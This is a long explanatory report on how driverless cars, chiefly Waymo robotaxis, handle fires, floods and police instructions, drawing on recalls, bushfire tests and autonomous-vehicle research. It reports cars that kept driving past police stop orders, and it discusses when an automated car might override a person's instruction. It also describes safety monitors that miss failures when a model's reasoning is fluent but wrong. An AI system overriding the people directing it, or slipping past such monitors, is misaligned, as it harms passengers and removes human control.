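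Freeway construction is a more ordinary danger, but it has produced the longest list of cases. In April and May 2026 Waymos entered freeway construction zones 13 times, six times in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes did not recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

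The second cause also matters when a car is escaping a fire or flood. A car that swerves away from one danger can end up in a worse one, so software that lets a car break rules to flee would need to compare the two dangers.

Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and resumed freeway trips that summer. Drawing on the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's vehicle regulator then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the driverless trips "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country and recalled its whole driverless fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles. The company said none of these events had caused a collision or an injury.

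### Missing a human instruction

In one of the freeway cases, in May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding to San Francisco when their Waymo entered a closed lane, swerved through traffic cones and accelerated to highway speed. Highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted "Stop, Waymo!", but the car kept going past a truck and road workers. Slade pressed the button that calls the company's support staff, but according to The Star, nobody answered until the car had left the highway by itself.

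The police had given a stop order and the passenger was trying to reach somebody who could help, but neither had any effect while the danger lasted. Nobody has suggested that the ADS had a good reason to keep going, so the case doesn't support the idea that a car might sometimes be right to ignore such an order. It does show that a request for help is of little use when the danger lasts a minute and the answer takes longer.

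In November another Waymo encountered a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly side by side to hold back the traffic behind them. It tried to overtake them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. A human driver would understand that the police were ordering traffic to stay behind them. The software may have treated the police cars as ordinary slow vehicles to pass.

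On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when an officer signalled a Waymo to stop. The car stopped, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this sequence from the company's filing.

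The car had recognised the officer's stop order and obeyed it, but its software dropped the order when traffic hid the officer, although nobody had withdrawn it. Smoke could hide a firefighter from a car's cameras in the same way. Waymo recalled the software for this defect as well and finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

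The same report describes a new federal inquiry into Waymos that pass stopped school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and Waymo had already updated its software to make the cars do so. Most of the violations under investigation happened after that update. In at least one case, according to Blasting News, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a remote worker had wrongly told a robotaxi to go past a school bus with its warning lights on.

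That last case complicates the rule that a car should do what people tell it. The worker had the authority to advise the car but was wrong about the road, and the car was already waiting. The ADS would have done better if it had given more weight to the flashing lights than to the worker's advice. On Interstate 280, however, the police were right and the car's normal rules were wrong for the situation.

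Police in Austin have complained that Waymos often do not respond to their hand signals, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*, an account of a private meeting between city officials and NHTSA. In a letter of 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. He rejected the argument that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and summoned the companies to present fixes.

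### What the crash figures measure

Waymo's main answer to such criticism is its crash record. In August 2026 the company said its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and by November it claimed 95%. Its data over 170 million driverless miles also showed that it was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) explains that the comparison is with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities.

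That is a reasonable basis for comparing ordinary driving, and modest errors in the method would not erase a difference this large. The benefit also applies to every trip, while most passengers will never encounter a wildfire. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver on a normal evening should probably give the crash figures more weight than what happened on Interstate 280.

But the figures cover only crashes, so they leave out the passenger stuck near the grass fire and the people who waited behind stalled cars in San Francisco. If a passenger died of smoke inhalation in a properly parked car, that death might not be included either.

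Rare dangers are also hard to see in an average crash rate. Waymo provides about half a million trips a week, or 26 million a year. If, for illustration, one trip in a million brought a car close to a dangerous fire or flood, that would be 26 trips a year. The cars could handle all 26 badly without changing the overall crash rate much, especially if some of them were empty, as both of the San Antonio cars were.

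### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

There is no public count of how many robotaxis have encountered a fire, including those that turned round without trouble, so public information can't show how often they fail in one. Cars that drive out of a smoky street without incident rarely make the news. Failures come to light unevenly, through bystanders' videos, recall reports, public hearings and, for the emergency call about Interstate 280, a reporter's records request.

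The companies' own logs may also be incomplete. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless vehicles, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Star) that the cars often do not detect that they are in trouble and so do not request help. If he is right, a count of help requests would leave out some of the worst events.

Even for the blackout, the best documented of these cases, dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals would not give a usable rate, because many of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or a vehicle standing in front, according to Waymo's filing. The company also said that it could not always tell whether a car had really needed help without an expert's review of each stop. For 4 July, reporters disagreed even on the number of stuck cars. ABC7 San Francisco reported dozens, while SlashGear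 reported around a dozen.

At a conference with the state commission in January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the figure, but said it still claimed confidentiality for the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the blackout with an ordinary Saturday.

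The growth of the fleet also makes trends hard to read. Waymo had about 700 cars early in 2025 and nearly 4,000 by August 2026. It issued three federal recalls in the roughly eight months before that August, and three in the 22 months before that. Recalls therefore came a little under three times as often, while the fleet grew more than fivefold. This fits the company's statement that the rate of unusual events is falling. However, a recall covers a defect rather than an event, and one recall can involve a single flooded car or 13 trips into construction zones.

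A fair comparison would also need a figure for human drivers in the same conditions. People also drive into floodwater, block fire engines and misread police signals, but nobody records how often they do so per fire or per flood. Discussing crowds and festivals in the same New York Times article, Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, said that some of what the industry calls edge cases are unusual only for driverless cars.

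## When is stopping more dangerous than driving on?

Stopping is more dangerous than driving on when a hazard will probably reach the car before help does and the car still has a passable way out. The simplest case is a car on a railway crossing, where the train will arrive before help and driving a few metres forward removes the danger at almost no risk. Fires and floods are harder to judge, because the hazard may never reach the car and the way out may be more dangerous than staying put.

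### The risk of an ordinary stop

Even on a normal day, stopping in a traffic lane carries some risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The paper is about cars that a person drives or assists remotely, and it cites an earlier simulation of such a car losing its radio link and braking in a straight line.

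The simulation in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) started from about 186,000 moments in drone recordings of cars following one another along a straight city street. In each simulated case, the front car suddenly braked to a standstill and the driver behind reacted after a fixed delay. The table gives the share of cases that ended in a rear-end collision. The ranges come from two models of how the driver behind brakes.

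| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes firmly | Front car brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These are not real-world crash rates, because the sample contains only cars that already had another car behind them, and many of the moments come from the same pair of cars a fraction of a second apart. The simulated car also could not steer, whereas a working automated driving system (ADS) can pull over. But any car that stops without a visible reason runs the same kind of risk, because the driver behind can see a red light and expect braking but can't see a lost radio link or a sensor problem. Gentler braking helps, but it lengthens the stop and so raises the chance of hitting something in front.

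Once the car has stopped, the risk depends on where it is. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, by García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, uses a ranking from BSI. Designated parking areas carry the lowest risk, followed by laybys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. Stopping where the car blocks a traffic lane carries the highest risk. The paper adds that a car stopped for severe weather may need to move again if conditions get worse, so the ADS should keep reassessing the car's position.

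That last point matters a great deal in a wildfire, because the ranking mainly reflects the danger from traffic. A car stopped on a soft shoulder covered in dry grass is safer from lorries than one stopped in the lane, but in much more danger from fire.

### Inside a parked car as a fire passes

The best measurements come from Australia, where researchers parked used cars in front of a bank of gas burners that imitated a passing fire. They recorded heat, smoke particles and poisonous gases in the cabin. They called the cabin "tenable" as long as an occupant could stay in it without intolerable irritation, significant loss of alertness or permanent harm to health.

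*Passenger vehicle burnover in bushfires* (Bushfire CRC, 2010) reports that the cabin air became untenable after 10.2 minutes on average, though this is only a rough guide because the tests varied in intensity. The shorter tests lasted less than four minutes, like a grass fire in a strong wind, and the longer ones lasted 12 to 15 minutes, like a forest fire with plenty of fuel. So people might often be able to sit out a grass fire in a car, but probably not a long forest fire.

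The ground under the car matters even more. In one test the researchers lit only the burners beneath the car, to imitate parking on short dry grass, and the cabin became untenable within a minute and a half. Flames touching the car from any side had almost the same effect. A driverless car that pulls onto a grassy verge could therefore put its passengers in much greater danger.

Smoke particles and gases from heated plastic usually made the cabin untenable before the heat did. Passengers can reduce both dangers by getting into the footwell under a woollen blanket. Bushfire CRC's *Cars put to the test in bushfire conditions* reports that parts of the cabin peaked at around 300°C, while the air low down under the blanket stayed at 40 to 50°C. Pointing the front of the car at the fire also helped, and an ADS could do that easily if it knew where the fire was. Air conditioning cooled the cabin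 at first but did not improve the chance of survival.

The cars were ordinary sedans, generally 10 to 20 years old, and the newer ones did worst because their plastic body parts failed sooner. A modern electric robotaxi would not necessarily do better. These tests also did not cover the effect of its large battery, which remains unknown.

Naomi Brown, then head of the Australasian council of fire authorities, concluded that a car offers a slightly better chance than open ground, but that survival is highly unlikely except in the mildest fires. The fire service in New South Wales had long described sheltering in a car as the second-best option, but reclassified it as an extreme risk after the tests.

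Deaths in real fires support this view. Pastor, Sebastià and colleagues report in *Performance analysis of a self-protection system for vehicles* that wildfires in Portugal killed more than 110 people in 2017, including 58 who died in or near their cars when fire overtook rural roads. In their own experiment, however, the air at head height inside a car never rose above 42.5°C when they covered the car with a fire-resistant sheet and burned cut pine branches nearby. But the fire was moderate, the flames did not touch the sheet, and in a real wildfire someone would have to cover the car in time.

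### What happened to drivers in the Camp Fire

The Camp Fire destroyed much of Paradise, a town in northern California, on 8 November 2018 and killed 85 people. It is the most useful single case because researchers reconstructed it almost minute by minute. *A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023), written for NIST, the US standards institute, bases this reconstruction on more than 2,600 observations from emergency crews, radio logs, photographs and other records.

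The fire started at about 6:20 a.m. It reached Concow by 7:30, and by 8:00 wind-blown embers were starting new fires in Paradise, another six kilometres away. About 40,000 people in the area had to leave. Some who left early drove out in normal traffic, while others took ten hours or more. Drives that normally took 25 minutes took several hours, if the road was passable.

Maranghides and colleagues identified 23 burnovers, places where the fire swept over a road or trapped people near it. Seven people died in three of these. NIST's *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations* attributes the burnovers to fire combined with gridlock. Once traffic stopped moving, the drivers faced the same danger as passengers in a driverless car that had stopped itself in the lane, even though they had not chosen to stop.

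Even so, leaving by car was much safer than these scenes suggest. Of the 85 people who died, 74 were at home and only ten were in or beside a vehicle. If most of the 40,000 evacuees travelled by road, roughly one in 4,000 died that way. That average combines people who drove out early in normal traffic with the hundreds the fire caught on the road, so it is a poor guide to the risk for someone already surrounded by flames. Many of those who died at home were old or ill, and some had no car or could not drive. A driverless car that came to the door and kept moving might have saved some of them.

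Stopping in the right places also saved many lives. Emergency crews directed people into 31 temporary refuges, including 14 car parks, seven stretches of road and six buildings. Link and Maranghides (2026) estimate in *Lessons learned from community-scale use of temporary refuge areas* that these refuges saved at least 261 lives and reduced the risk to at least 961 other people. They know of no casualties in any of the refuges.

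This is strong evidence for stopping on a wide, bare surface, but it does not show that such places are safe for a car without firefighters' help. Firefighters defended about half of the refuges that residents used, and they often chose the site after seeing what was burning nearby. South of Paradise, for example, crews turned back drivers who had met flames on Clark Road and sent them to the car parks of a hotel and a hardware shop. Those drivers were safer because they drove to a better place before stopping.

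The roads offered little protection. Along the burned-over part of Pentz Road, vegetation grew within a metre of the roadway, so a car pulling over to let others pass would have moved closer to the fuel. Visibility near the town's hospital fell at times to less than two metres, so many drivers could not have seen a good place to stop.

### When moving is worse

Driving through smoke is dangerous for human drivers and driverless cars alike. In January 2012, smoke from a brush fire mixed with fog over Interstate 75 in Florida, and 11 people died in a series of crashes. Police had closed the highway earlier that night and then reopened it. The drivers were not fleeing anything, so stopping before the smoke would have been better.

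People fleeing a fire by car can also drive into it. *Could Autonomous Vehicles Save Lives in Disasters?* (Boswell and Riggs, 2017) recounts how a family in northern California took their usual route out and met a wall of flames. A fire crew happened to be there and directed them to another road. In Paradise, emergency workers near the hospital sent some drivers north and others south, because each worker knew only part of the situation. Fire blocked both directions, and the drivers eventually sheltered in the hospital's car parks.

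Victoria's Country Fire Authority, as quoted by the motoring site carsales, warns that driving during a bushfire is extremely dangerous and tells people to leave early. A driver who meets smoke or flames should turn round and drive to safety if possible, or otherwise park in a clearing away from dense bush, preferably behind a wall or rocks. Fire Safe Marin's *What are temporary areas of refuge?* tells people in a fire-prone county north of San Francisco that if their route is blocked, they can park far from vegetation and buildings, close the windows and wait for the fire to pass.

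Chelsea Burkett, a spokesperson for the California fire agency Cal Fire, told the Miami Herald that she would rather people obeyed evacuation orders than used refuges. Publishing a list of refuges might lead some residents to delay leaving. A car company would avoid most of that problem by storing the list in its software, as long as the car treated the refuges as a last resort.

### Floods

In a flood, the usual mistake is to keep going. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than half of flood drownings to people driving into dangerous water. The US National Weather Service warns that 15 cm of water reaches the bottom of most cars and can make them stall or lose control. About 30 cm floats many cars, and 60 cm of rushing water can carry away most vehicles, including pickups.

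A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water, so even shallow water can lift one that weighs more than a tonne. A 1,500 kg car with a base of 8 square metres needs to sink only 19 cm into the water. If its floor is 15 cm above the road, it floats in about 34 cm of water. A 2,200 kg electric car with the same shape floats in about 43 cm. Real cars leak, which delays floating, but their tyres lose grip before the car lifts off.

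Moving water is dangerous at smaller depths because it also pushes the car sideways. Australian engineers proposed limits in 2011 that combine depth and speed:

| Vehicle | Greatest depth in still water | Greatest depth × flow speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small car | 0.3 m | 0.3 m²/s |
| Large car | 0.4 m | 0.45 m²/s |
| Large four-wheel drive | 0.5 m | 0.6 m²/s |

By this rule, a small car in water flowing at 2 metres a second, a fast walking pace, reaches its limit at a depth of 15 cm. A driverless car's ordinary sensors cannot reliably measure the water's speed or depth, so the car should stop before entering any water of unknown depth.

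But it should not stay there if the water is rising. Suppose a small car stops on dry road at the bottom of a dip and the water rises by 10 cm every ten minutes. The water reaches the car's limit for still water in half an hour, and its limit for flowing water much sooner. Reversing 50 metres uphill carries almost no risk in the first few minutes, but may be impossible by the time the water reaches the limit.

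### Comparing the two choices

The expected harm of a choice is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how severe it would be. For a car that could either stay or move:

**Harm of staying** = chance that the hazard arrives before rescue × severity if it does

**Harm of moving** = (chance of a crash × severity of the crash) + (chance of meeting the hazard on the way × severity of meeting it)

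How much harm staying would do depends heavily on where the car stops, as the Australian tests and the refuges in Paradise show. An ordinary stop in a lane would increase that harm by adding the risk of a collision from behind, which the example leaves out for brevity.

Fire engineers make a related comparison between two times when they design buildings. The available safe escape time runs from the start of a fire until conditions become untenable. The required safe escape time is how long people need to get out, including the time to detect the fire, receive a warning, decide to leave and travel. A design passes if the available time exceeds the required time by a margin for error.

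Suppose the two passengers in the canyon taxi are three kilometres from a fire that is heading straight for them. In the Camp Fire, embers covered the six kilometres from Concow to Paradise in about half an hour. At that pace, embers would reach the taxi in about 15 minutes. On Interstate 280, an officer moved the stranded Waymo about half an hour after the company's emergency call, so a similar rescue would take about twice as long as the passengers have.

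Driving out might take 11 minutes: two to recognise the danger, one to turn round and eight to cover four kilometres at 30 km/h. That leaves a margin of four minutes, which the car would lose if it first waited five minutes for a remote worker to answer. A traffic jam would have the same effect, and the car would then need to look for a refuge.

### A worked example

Neither time is certain, and the fire may turn away, so the decision still depends on probabilities. The numbers below are invented for illustration and show expected deaths among the two passengers.

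| Outcome | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane: fire arrives before rescue | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Move: serious crash | 2% | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Move: car meets the fire | 3% | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.034 if the taxi moves and 0.12 if it stays. Staying is about three and a half times as dangerous, so the taxi should turn round and leave.

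Suppose a remote worker learns that embers have started new fires further down the canyon. The chance of meeting fire on the way out rises from 3% to 20%, and nothing else changes. Driving out would now mean 0.204 expected deaths, so the taxi should stay. Staying becomes the safer choice once the chance of meeting fire passes about 12%. A car that knows the position of the main fire but not of the new ones could easily drive out when it should stay.

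There may be a better choice than staying in the lane or driving out. Suppose there is a bare gravel car park 300 metres back up the road, where the fire is just as likely to arrive but the expected number of deaths if it does is 0.05 instead of 0.6. Sheltering there gives 0.01 expected deaths, plus a very small risk from the short drive. That total is lower than for either of the other choices, with either set of numbers. But the 0.05 is a guess, and the best evidence for such a low figure comes from refuges where firefighters were often present.

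The risk to people outside the car also counts. Suppose the stopped taxi blocks the only lane out, delaying 60 people in the cars behind it and raising each person's chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points. That adds 0.12 expected deaths to staying, for a total of 0.24. Even with new fires down the canyon, moving is now less harmful overall, although it is more dangerous for the two passengers.

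I would not want a car to settle that conflict by driving its passengers towards the flames. It can usually avoid the conflict by clearing the lane, for example by pulling into a driveway or the gravel car park. Moving can also harm people outside the car, for example if it turns into the path of a fire engine, so a full calculation would include the risk to them from both stopping and moving.

Nobody has measured most of these inputs for a real driverless car, so the formula is most useful when one choice is better by a wide margin, or when it shows which missing fact would change the answer. It doesn't determine how wide the margin should be before a car may refuse a person's order.

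### When hundreds of cars stop

The Palisades fire in Los Angeles showed how quickly stopped cars can block an evacuation route. On the morning of 7 January 2025, thousands of residents left at once, and traffic stopped on Sunset Boulevard and the Pacific Coast Highway, according to Haskell (2026), in *Chaotic evacuation, traffic control during Palisades Fire was a 'huge miss'*. The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) had gathered its engines on the way out, at the junction of Sunset Boulevard and Palisades Drive. The department acknowledged in its own review that this hindered both the evacuation and the firefighters (LAFD, 2025).

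At about 11:20 a.m. embers started fires at that junction, and police told drivers to abandon their cars. The department describes the result as "gridlock and chaos". Fifteen minutes later, vehicles in both lanes of Palisades Drive were still obstructing fire engines. The evacuation order did not come until 12:07 p.m., according to PBS's *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades fire*.

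Bulldozers then pushed the cars aside, though the number is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Palisades residents face traffic gridlock, panic as fire blazes through community* (2025) reported roughly 30 that day, while the BBC's *Fire department bulldozer heads down Sunset Boulevard* reported nearly 200. A firefighter explained that crews could not drive the cars away because drivers had taken their keys.

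Nearly all the residents reached safety, so getting out and walking may well have been the right choice for the people at the junction. But their abandoned cars got in the way of the drivers behind them and the fire crews. In Paradise, Maranghides and colleagues counted 235 abandoned vehicles, 58% of them burned. There were 85 along just 1.6 kilometres of Skyway, the main road through town. Abandoned cars also blocked Bille Road, a cross-town route, for nearly 11 hours.

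Driverless cars could make such a blockage more likely, because they may all respond to the same conditions in the same way. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cars leaving by a single lane run the same software. If each of the 300 has an independent 1% chance of stopping in the lane, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. On a road carrying 600 cars an hour, a ten-minute stop holds up 100 cars.

It is optimistic to assume that driverless cars will stop independently of one another. If the software stops a car whenever smoke reduces visibility below some limit, and the smoke is thick at one bend, the first driverless car to reach the bend will stop there. Remote staff may get it moving again, but the next one will stop at the same place. Human drivers vary more, so some would stop while others would creep through, perhaps unwisely, and keep part of the queue moving.

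Help would also be slow to arrive. If all 300 cars sent a request for help and each request took a worker two minutes, ten workers would need an hour to answer them all. The San Francisco blackout caused this kind of backlog even though there was no fire.

The stay-or-move formula can miss this problem if each car counts only its own passengers. The first car to stop causes most of the delay, yet its calculation may show that stopping is slightly safer. A fleet operator should therefore test the formula on the whole queue as well as on single cars.

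A fleet also has advantages over a queue of human drivers. An empty driverless car does not need a key, so it could drive itself off the road after its passengers had walked away, if its software could operate in the smoke. In Paradise, emergency crews got vehicles off burning roads by filling car parks and streets that were not yet burning. A company with working communications could send hundreds of driverless cars to such places at once. Boswell and Riggs proposed sending driverless vehicles to wake and collect people in the path of a fire, but acknowledged that a system failure during the evacuation could make the disaster worse.

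On an evacuation route, the usual preference for stopping early needs at least one change. A car that can still move should get out of the lane before it stops, and it should stop on bare ground rather than dry grass, even if it has to drive further.

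## Can a car recognise an unfamiliar danger and plan an escape?

On the evidence so far, a car can do this only partly. Researchers have built software that often notices when a scene is unusual, and some that can pick a safer place and plan a path to it. But they have tested it mostly in simulators, on photographs, and on drones and boats, so nobody knows how well it would get a car away from a real fire. To escape, a car has to notice that something is unfamiliar, work out what it threatens, choose a safer place and get there. If the car has already stopped, it also has to start moving again.

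### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

Software that learns from examples works best on scenes that resemble them. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising a scene unlike those examples. Some detectors estimate the uncertainty in the vision software's identifications. Others turn each camera image into a list of numbers and measure how far that list is from the lists for ordinary driving.

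Both kinds can miss a scene in which every object is familiar but the combination is not. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, called this a semantic anomaly. One of their examples is a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, which a Tesla displayed as a stream of real ones. In a stalled wildfire evacuation, the cars, people and road are similarly familiar, but the cars are empty and the people are running.

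One monitor checked a simulated car's camera twice a second. An object detector turned each image into short descriptions, and a language model reasoned about whether anything in them might confuse the car. The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, while two conventional detectors caught 30% and 48%. But it also raised an alarm on 22% of ordinary observations, or about once every two seconds. The scoring was also lenient, since a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a success.

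The object detector caused most of the errors. With perfect descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarms fell to 8%. But it caught only 9% of the vision software's own mistakes, while one of the conventional detectors caught 80%. Mistaking smoke for pedestrians is that sort of error, so a car would probably need both kinds of monitor.

Asking a language model about every scene is also slow. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, split the work into a fast alarm and a slower judgement, in a system called AESOP. The alarm uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. AESOP stores the embeddings of past safe scenes and compares each new one with them. In the simplest version, where *e* is the new embedding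 and *eᵢ* a stored one, the score is:

**Anomaly score** = −(largest value of *eᵢ* · *e* / (‖*eᵢ*‖ ‖*e*‖) over all stored scenes)

The fraction is close to 1 when two scenes are alike, so a scene with no close match gets a high score. The alarm goes off when a scene scores higher than 95% of the safe scenes. With a small model, this check runs about 20 times a second on a computer that a drone can carry.

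An unfamiliar scene may be harmless. In one test, a keyboard on the ground set off a drone's alarm, but the slower language model correctly let the drone land. In written scenarios for a flying taxi, the best version of this second stage ordered a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. The same language model took an average of 19 seconds to answer in the team's timing test.

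New places can also cause false alarms. When Sinha and colleagues used embeddings made directly from images and left routes with anomalies out of the stored scenes, false alarms rose from 5% to 57%. The software was flagging streets it had no record of. A robotaxi company that expands to a new city could have the same problem.

### Working out what the danger threatens

To escape, a car needs to know which places are dangerous. FORTRESS, a system that Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, does much of this work in advance. While a robot is operating normally, a language model lists about ten kinds of trouble, such as "high temperature" or "near human". The software later compares a description of each nearby place with that list:

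**Hazard at a place** = threshold − distance in meaning between the place's description and the kind of trouble

A positive value marks the place as dangerous. FORTRESS sets the threshold using safe past scenes, so it marks a place as dangerous if the place is closer to "high temperature" than nearly all of those scenes were. It can therefore reject a burning roof without any earlier example of one.

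This is useful, but it does not measure the fire's size, speed or direction. Most of the tests also used written descriptions in which somebody had already named the danger, which is easier than recognising it from camera images of smoke.

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to analyse real driving photographs. The model described the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the surroundings separately before judging the scene. A large commercial model labelled nearly 10,000 images this way, and people reviewed about half of the labels. The team then trained a much smaller model on reviewed examples, which responds in 0.08 seconds. Unusual light and fog remained the hardest to detect, which suggests that smoke would also be hard to detect. A single photograph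 also can't show whether a fire is getting closer.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Marques, Fang and colleagues drew a simulated car's planned path on its camera image and asked two models whether the path was safe. Without adjustment, one model flagged only 5% of the paths that led to a collision, and the other only 39%.

The team improved this with conformal prediction, a way of setting an alarm threshold from past mistakes. In the basic version, engineers collect *n* paths known to be unsafe, score how wrong the model was about each, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share *α* of unsafe paths, they set the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 unsafe paths and a limit of 10%, that is the 90th score. The system then scores each new path as though it were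 unsafe and raises the alarm if the score is at or below the threshold.

The adjusted models caught nearly nine in ten unsafe paths but also flagged about half of the safe ones. The guarantee holds only if new cases statistically resemble the old ones, and a fire unlike anything in the data would break that assumption. A path counts as unsafe only if it leads to a collision within 2.5 seconds, so one that ends beside a burning house would count as safe.

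*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a car's action suits the scene. A model watches a video with the ending hidden and predicts what the car should do, and the monitor compares this prediction with what the car did. One version caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, the kind of mistake that could take a car into a flood. The model can choose only among continuing, slowing, stopping and waiting, so it cannot predict that the car should turn round and leave.

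Some newer driving models write out their reasoning as they plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare this reasoning with the planned path, and at least one does so more than ten times a second. But such a monitor cannot catch a bad plan that matches the model's mistaken reasoning, such as "the road is clear, so continue". In *Lost in Fog* (2026), researchers added heavy artificial noise to the camera images. The model kept producing fluent explanations that had little to do with safety, and a monitor based on them caught only 63% of the failures. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that engineers include language in all such models mainly to handle rare events, for which there is the least training data.

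### How many of the alarms would be false

The table gives each monitor's main results, using the best version where the researchers tested several. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the tests differ so much.

| Monitor | Tested on | Dangers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Simulated driving | 92% | 22% |
| Sinha and colleagues, fast alarm | Simulated driving, with perfect object labels | 95% | 5% |
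| Ganai and colleagues | Written descriptions of driving scenes | 83% | 2% |
| Brusnicki and colleagues | Real photographs | 91% | about 3% |
| Marques and colleagues | Simulated driving, collisions only | 88–90% | 45–52% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Computer-generated video | 77% | 12% |

Even a 3% false-alarm rate is high when real dangers are rare. About half of the photographs in Brusnicki and colleagues' test set showed an anomaly. If only one in 10,000 did, the monitor would raise roughly 350 false alarms for every anomaly it caught.

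If every alarm made the car stop, the monitor would cause the problem it was meant to solve. If every alarm went to a remote worker and took two minutes to handle, a fleet of 4,000 cars with one false alarm per car per hour would need about 130 workers. A better first response is minor and reversible, such as slowing slightly, checking a fire map or looking again with a thermal camera.

The acceptable delay depends on the danger. One version of Adejumo and colleagues' monitor took a median of 47 seconds to respond, even on a powerful data-centre processor. That would be tolerable for a wildfire three kilometres away, but a car approaching a flooded road at 40 mph would travel more than 800 metres in that time.

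### Rehearsing rare dangers in simulation

Driverless car companies cannot test every software change in a real wildfire, so they need simulations. A generative world model can create these. It is a program that learns from video how scenes usually develop and can then produce new scenes, for example from a written description. Waymo introduced one in 2026. Adejumo and colleagues used Cosmos 3, from the chip company NVIDIA, to make videos from a catalogue of 112 scenarios. They based 42 of the scenarios on real incidents, including Waymo's flooded-road failure. Every scenario includes both a suitable and an unsuitable action by the car.

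Simulation lets engineers find faults, such as a car's software driving into a flood, without risking anyone's life. They can rerun the scene with different light, traffic or smoke density, then check whether a fix works.

But a simulation cannot show how often a car will meet such a danger or fail to handle it, because the engineers choose how often each scene appears. A simulated video may also look realistic but get the physics wrong, with flames that spread at the wrong speed or smoke that a real laser would not penetrate. Adejumo and colleagues estimated speeds from their videos well enough to tell stopping from slowing, but the estimates were not calibrated measurements.

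Testing on new versions of familiar scenes can also make software look better than it is. A model tested by Adejumo and colleagues was right 94% of the time on new versions of scenarios it had trained on, but about 73% of the time on groups of scenes it had not trained on. Detection errors can also cause false alarms. In experiments by Elhafsi and colleagues, the object detector reported billboards that were not there, probably because of lighting effects in the simulator.

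Testing an escape plan requires a simulation that responds to the car's movements. A fixed video can test whether software recognises a fire, but if the car turns round, the simulator has to generate the road behind it, the oncoming traffic and the fire's next position.

### Choosing a safer place

A Ford patent gives a clear method for choosing where to stop. Maus, Srinivasan and Kotte (2022), in *Vehicle anomalous-condition response during autonomous driving*, describe these steps:

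1. The computer ranks the possible minimal risk manoeuvres by expected risk.
2. As the car moves, the computer keeps updating the distance to a suitable end point for each one.
3. When something goes wrong, the type of problem sets a limit on how far the car may go.
4. The car performs the best-ranked manoeuvre whose end point is within that limit.

Suppose the ranking puts leaving the highway first, stopping on the shoulder second and stopping in the lane third. If the next exit is 1.5 kilometres ahead, a car that can still drive two kilometres after a minor fault would take the exit, while a car that can drive only 200 metres after a serious fault would stop on the shoulder.

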